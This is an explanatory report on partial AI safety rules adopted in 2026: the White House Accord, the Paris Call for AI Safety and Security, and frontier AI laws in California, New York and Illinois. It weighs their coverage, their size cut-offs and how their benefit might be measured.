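Governments and companies have begun to adopt rules that cover only part of the industry. In late September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: the chipmaker Nvidia and the developers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that "super intelligence" in the accord refers broadly to AI. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

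Stronger safety measures could reduce risk less than expected, even if every company adopts them, because companies may respond by speeding up. In Gan's model of competing labs, raising the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5% to 25% leads the labs to raise the share they use for capability from 50% to 75%. The risk then falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited speed.

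The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Its signatories include six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

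*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the signatories promised ways to shut models down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak, and it does lack deadlines and common limits on risk. But its main promises don't depend on everyone joining. OpenAI can shut down its own model whether or not Google can, and an alert from one company may help another prevent the same accident. If the signatories keep these promises, the Call will still have some value without the United States and China, though it will cover less and leave malicious users with plenty of other models to choose from.

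Three American states have passed binding laws, aimed mainly at large developers:

| State law | Main size cut-off | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over $500 million in annual revenue, and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
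| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

*New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, outlines that law's reporting duties, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover many of the same companies, so the second and third add duties more than coverage. Anterola and colleagues report that the California and New York laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

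A size cut-off makes sense for accidents if small developers have less dangerous models, but less so for misuse, since an attacker may need only one capable model outside the rules. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to capability. Scher and colleagues estimated that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was near the frontier when they wrote, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or one twenty-fifth of California's cut-off. This gap in coverage matters less for now because these laws mostly require companies to disclose and report, and each report is useful even if an exempt developer files none.

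None of these rules has a measured benefit yet. Two of the state laws are not in force, the Paris Call is less than a month old, and California's law has applied for less than a year. To measure the benefit, researchers could have outside testers try the same prohibited tasks on covered and exempt models before and after a rule takes effect. Counting incident reports won't settle the matter, because a duty to report can make the number of known incidents rise while the true number falls. To estimate how many malicious users switch, developers would have to share anonymised records of blocked accounts. If one company blocked 1,000 accounts and 600 of the same users soon opened accounts with its competitors, the share who switch, s, would be at least 60%, and the safeguard would have prevented at most 400 of them from getting help.
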